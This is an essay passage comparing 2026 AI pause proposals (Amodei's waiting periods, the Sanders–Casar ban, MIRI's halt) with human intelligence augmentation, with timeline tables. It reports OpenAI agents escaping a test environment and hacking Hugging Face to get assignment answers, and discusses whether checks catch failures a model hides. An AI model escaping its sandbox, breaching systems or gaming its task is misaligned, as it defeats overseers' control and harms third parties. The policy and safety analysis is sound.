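Musk has described Neuralink's mission as joining AI if people can't beat it. Altman wrote in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, that superhuman AI would arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome, because two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict. His definition of a merger was loose enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot.

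Merger works as a strategy only if the human keeps contributing as the machine improves. People think slowly and need time to approve what a machine produces in their name, so a person who kept pace with a superintelligence would be delegating nearly everything to it. Neither man relies on merger alone. Musk has said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Both men quickly backed Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026, according to *AI* by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026).

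In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, preferred speeding up certain technologies to slowing down all of them. He favoured those that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software, and that don't concentrate power. He also saw brain-computer interfaces as a way to keep people involved in decisions that machines would otherwise make alone.

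In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin added an emergency brake under which large AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a new authorisation each week. By withholding their signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Buterin would build this system only if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak, whereas MIRI would start with a halt.

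### The pause proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their proposal would therefore not restrict narrow AI. Even a future slowdown might not restrict general assistants, because the signatories were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build more AI.

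The case for slowing AI development became more concrete that summer. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

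*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law. According to Parekh's summary, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed firms could block a release or further training, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. The law would also block models whose abilities passed set thresholds without matching gains in safety.

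The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a newly trained, significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and has postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

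Such a law would not apply to a company that made only speech decoders. It would also place no direct requirements on a company that sold AI tutors running on someone else's frontier model, though that company might wait longer for upgrades.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and careful companies can make it safe. In September he explained why he had come to favour slowing down. Researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the models of 2023, which were too weak, but they can learn what works and what goes wrong from current ones. He thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI would use the time to produce better researchers, which takes much longer than a year or two.

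Critics doubt that the plan would gain even a year. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down a little, when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability. The most that a waiting period could then add is

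*total delay = number of generations × length of each wait*

With Anthropic's 14 days, the total is 84 days. With 60 to 90 days, it is 360 to 540 days, or about one to one and a half years, which is within the range Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because people and older models would continue research during each wait.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. Whether they can is the main disagreement between Amodei and MIRI. An extra year or two might be enough if Amodei is right, but MIRI thinks the problem is beyond the companies even with that time.

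The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law.

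*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if people could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A chess engine, a speech decoder and a polygenic score are too narrow to meet either definition.

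It is less clear that assistants and tutors would be allowed. The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and it might cover general models already on sale because the sponsors do not specify which humans a system has to match. It could also cover an algebra tutor built on such a model, since a developer can make the tutor general again by changing its instructions. The temporary pause applies to "advanced AI", but the summary does not define the term, so it is also unclear whether a laboratory could keep training a large narrow model for biology.

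Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, have drafted an international agreement that would constrain augmentation less. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to current, safe applications.

Narrow systems would fit easily under a limit on scale. The speech decoder in the home study takes up to 36 hours to train on one consumer graphics card. At roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 10¹⁹ operations. Outside estimates for training GPT-4, a frontier model from 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than a million times as many.

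AI tutors could continue to run on existing models, which taught about as well as human tutors in the StudentBench trial. Researchers who rely on general assistants would lose more, because the assistants would stop improving. A pause of this kind would therefore allow most of the augmentation described so far, and would mainly give up future gains from assistants.

### Agreement, verification and defection

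| | Augmentation without a pause | A halt, as MIRI wants | A slowdown, as Amodei wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Nothing | Large training runs and dangerous research | Models whose safety lags behind their abilities |
| Who must agree | Users, plus regulators for medical products | The United States and China, then others | Congress, then other countries |
| How inspectors check | No limits to enforce | Inspection of chips and research | Audits and evaluators inside companies |
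| When benefits arrive | Now for assistants, decades for genetics | At once, for as long as the halt holds | Over a year or two |
| If one country defects | The AI race continues as before | It may build superintelligence unless others stop it | It may catch up with the leader |

Augmentation does not require a treaty, because a country can train its researchers better whatever its rivals do, and it benefits even if they do nothing. But because augmentation requires nothing of rivals, it also does not restrain anyone from developing frontier AI.

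A pause has the opposite problem, because each company would accept one only if the others did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the company's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

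According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each of six generations could also use up that entire lead. Amodei therefore wants both coordination with China and tighter controls on exports that would help it catch up. China may see little reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back, although it might still want to avoid a disaster.

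Any agreement also has to be verifiable. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, recommends a consortium to speed up work on verification technology, which suggests that governments do not yet have all the technology they need. A large training run is relatively easy to detect because it requires thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Research is harder to detect, since a few people can work out a better training method on ordinary computers.

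This problem grows the longer a pause lasts. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every two years, the requirement would fall about a thousandfold in 20 years. A limit that was safe at the start would then permit systems a thousand times as efficient. This is a good reason to restrict research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose, even though it makes the agreement much harder to enforce.

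### How much time each means needs

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expects AI to surpass human researchers very soon unless its development slows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

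Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecast also changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines than before, and its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The new evidence may well justify the change, but a forecast that changed this much in three months could change again.

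A simple model from METR itself leaves more time. It predicts that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032, according to Noahpinion.

These dates can be compared with the time augmentation needs. If enhanced people must finish the alignment work before dangerous AI arrives,

*pause needed = year they are ready + years of work − year dangerous AI would arrive*

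MIRI says the work would take years or decades, so the table uses ten years. It also uses 2028 to represent the AI Futures Project's view and 2040 as a much later date for comparison. The years when people would be ready are rough estimates, and a drug or stimulator for adults would be ready by 2037 only if trials go well.

| Means | People ready | Work finished | Pause if AI arrives in 2028 | Pause if AI arrives in 2040 |
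|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 2027 | 2037 | 9 years | None |
| AI teaching, over a four-year degree | 2031 | 2041 | 13 years | 1 year |
| New drug or stimulator for adults | 2037 | 2047 | 19 years | 7 years |
| Embryo selection | 2055 | 2065 | 37 years | 25 years |

If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, no form of augmentation will be ready in time without a pause of about a decade. Amodei's extra year or two would make little difference. If dangerous AI arrived in 2032, the date in METR's model, the pause needed for each form would be only four years shorter. The forecast therefore supports MIRI's claim that augmentation cannot keep up with an unrestrained AI race, even for people who reject the rest of MIRI's argument.

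If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2040, augmentation without a pause is much more plausible, at least for assistants and teaching. But nobody can be sure of having that long, so someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 could reasonably start on augmentation now and still want governments to be able to impose a pause.

In the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would also provide some of the missing time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". The ten-year delay would help augmentation through assistants and teaching, but a child born in 2027 after embryo selection would be only 13 in 2040.

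The table is generous to augmentation in counting people as ready once they have received the treatment or finished the course. None of the first three means has yet produced anyone as able as MIRI thinks the work requires.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

AI companies plan to let AI do much of the alignment research. This is faster because the AI already exists and the plan doesn't need a new generation of researchers. Amodei's plan allows this, since Anthropic can use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait.

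The approach has already had some success. In one project, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Noahpinion reports that they improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time.

That project had a way to measure success, whereas MIRI's objection concerns problems that lack one. MIRI argues that an AI able to solve what the best researchers cannot would already be clever enough to be dangerous. Developers would also have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposal was safe.

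People could check AI-generated alignment proposals themselves, but even good reviewers would accept many that don't work. Suppose AI agents produce 100 proposals, five of which would work, and a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of judging each one correctly. The reviewer accepts four of the five good proposals and 19 of the 95 bad ones, so only 17 per cent of the accepted proposals work. A reviewer who was right 95 per cent of the time would accept about five good and five bad. A 50 per cent success rate would still be a poor basis for building a superintelligence, but researchers could examine ten proposals far more thoroughly than 23 in further tests.

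Supporters of automated research can reply that the problem can be solved in steps. Researchers could use a fairly safe model to help align a slightly stronger one, check the result, and repeat. This works only if each check detects the failures that matter, including any that a model is trying to hide. MIRI thinks such checks will fail once the AI becomes more capable than the people checking it.

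Augmentation could be valuable even if it only modestly improved researchers' ability to spot flawed proposals, because AI agents already supply ideas and experiments faster than people can assess them. Developers could test a tool for this purpose fairly soon by having researchers judge old proposals whose outcomes are known, with and without its help.

### Objections to making people smarter

Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. Better general reasoning helps an engineer at an AI company as much as a safety researcher, and the company can usually pay more. The same is true of AI assistants, which programmers at these companies already use heavily. Supporters of augmentation could offer new tools to safety researchers first, but would find it hard to keep useful ones from everyone else.

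This objection is strong against augmentation during a race and weaker once frontier development has stopped, which is another reason to pause first, as MIRI proposes. It still applies during a long pause, because more capable researchers would be better at finding methods that make dangerous AI possible with few chips, and a ban on such research would have to restrain some of the cleverest people alive.

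Enhanced people might also seize power. MIRI accepts that this is a reasonable worry but expects the problem to be manageable if they "start out visibly altruistic and charitable", if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution. An institution could interview adult volunteers to assess their altruism, although clever people can feign it. This screening would not be possible for people enhanced as embryos.

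A small enhanced elite would be less dangerous than a hostile superintelligence in some respects, because its members would sleep, age and disagree with one another, and could not copy themselves thousands of times. Making augmentation widely available would reduce the danger further, which is consistent with Buterin's dislike of concentrated power. But it would also augment more of the people who are building dangerous AI, which could increase the risk from AI.

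Enhanced people's values could also change. MIRI replies that modestly smarter people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI's motives may be alien even if it sounds friendly. That argument is reasonable for people enhanced by better teaching or embryo selection, but less reassuring for someone who relies on an AI assistant all day, because the company that trains the assistant could influence that person's opinions. Keep The Future Human warns about AI designed for personalised persuasion and proposes assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

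Finally, the gains from augmentation may be too small to matter against a superintelligence. This is a serious problem for a merger, because people would have to keep up with AI as it improves. MIRI does not expect enhanced people to compete with a superintelligence. They would have to understand how to build a safe one while nobody was building an unsafe one, and a fixed improvement might be enough for that.

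The improvement would still have to be large. An IQ of 175, which one person in 3.5 million reaches, is a rough stand-in for von Neumann's ability. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so roughly one child a year would reach that level. If every child came from the best of ten embryos, chosen with a score that explains 20 per cent of the variance in IQ, the rate would rise to about one in 660,000, or five children a year. In practice, few parents would take part, and IQ scores mean little at such extremes. Shulman and Bostrom's repeated selection might produce much larger gains, but no child has yet been born that way.
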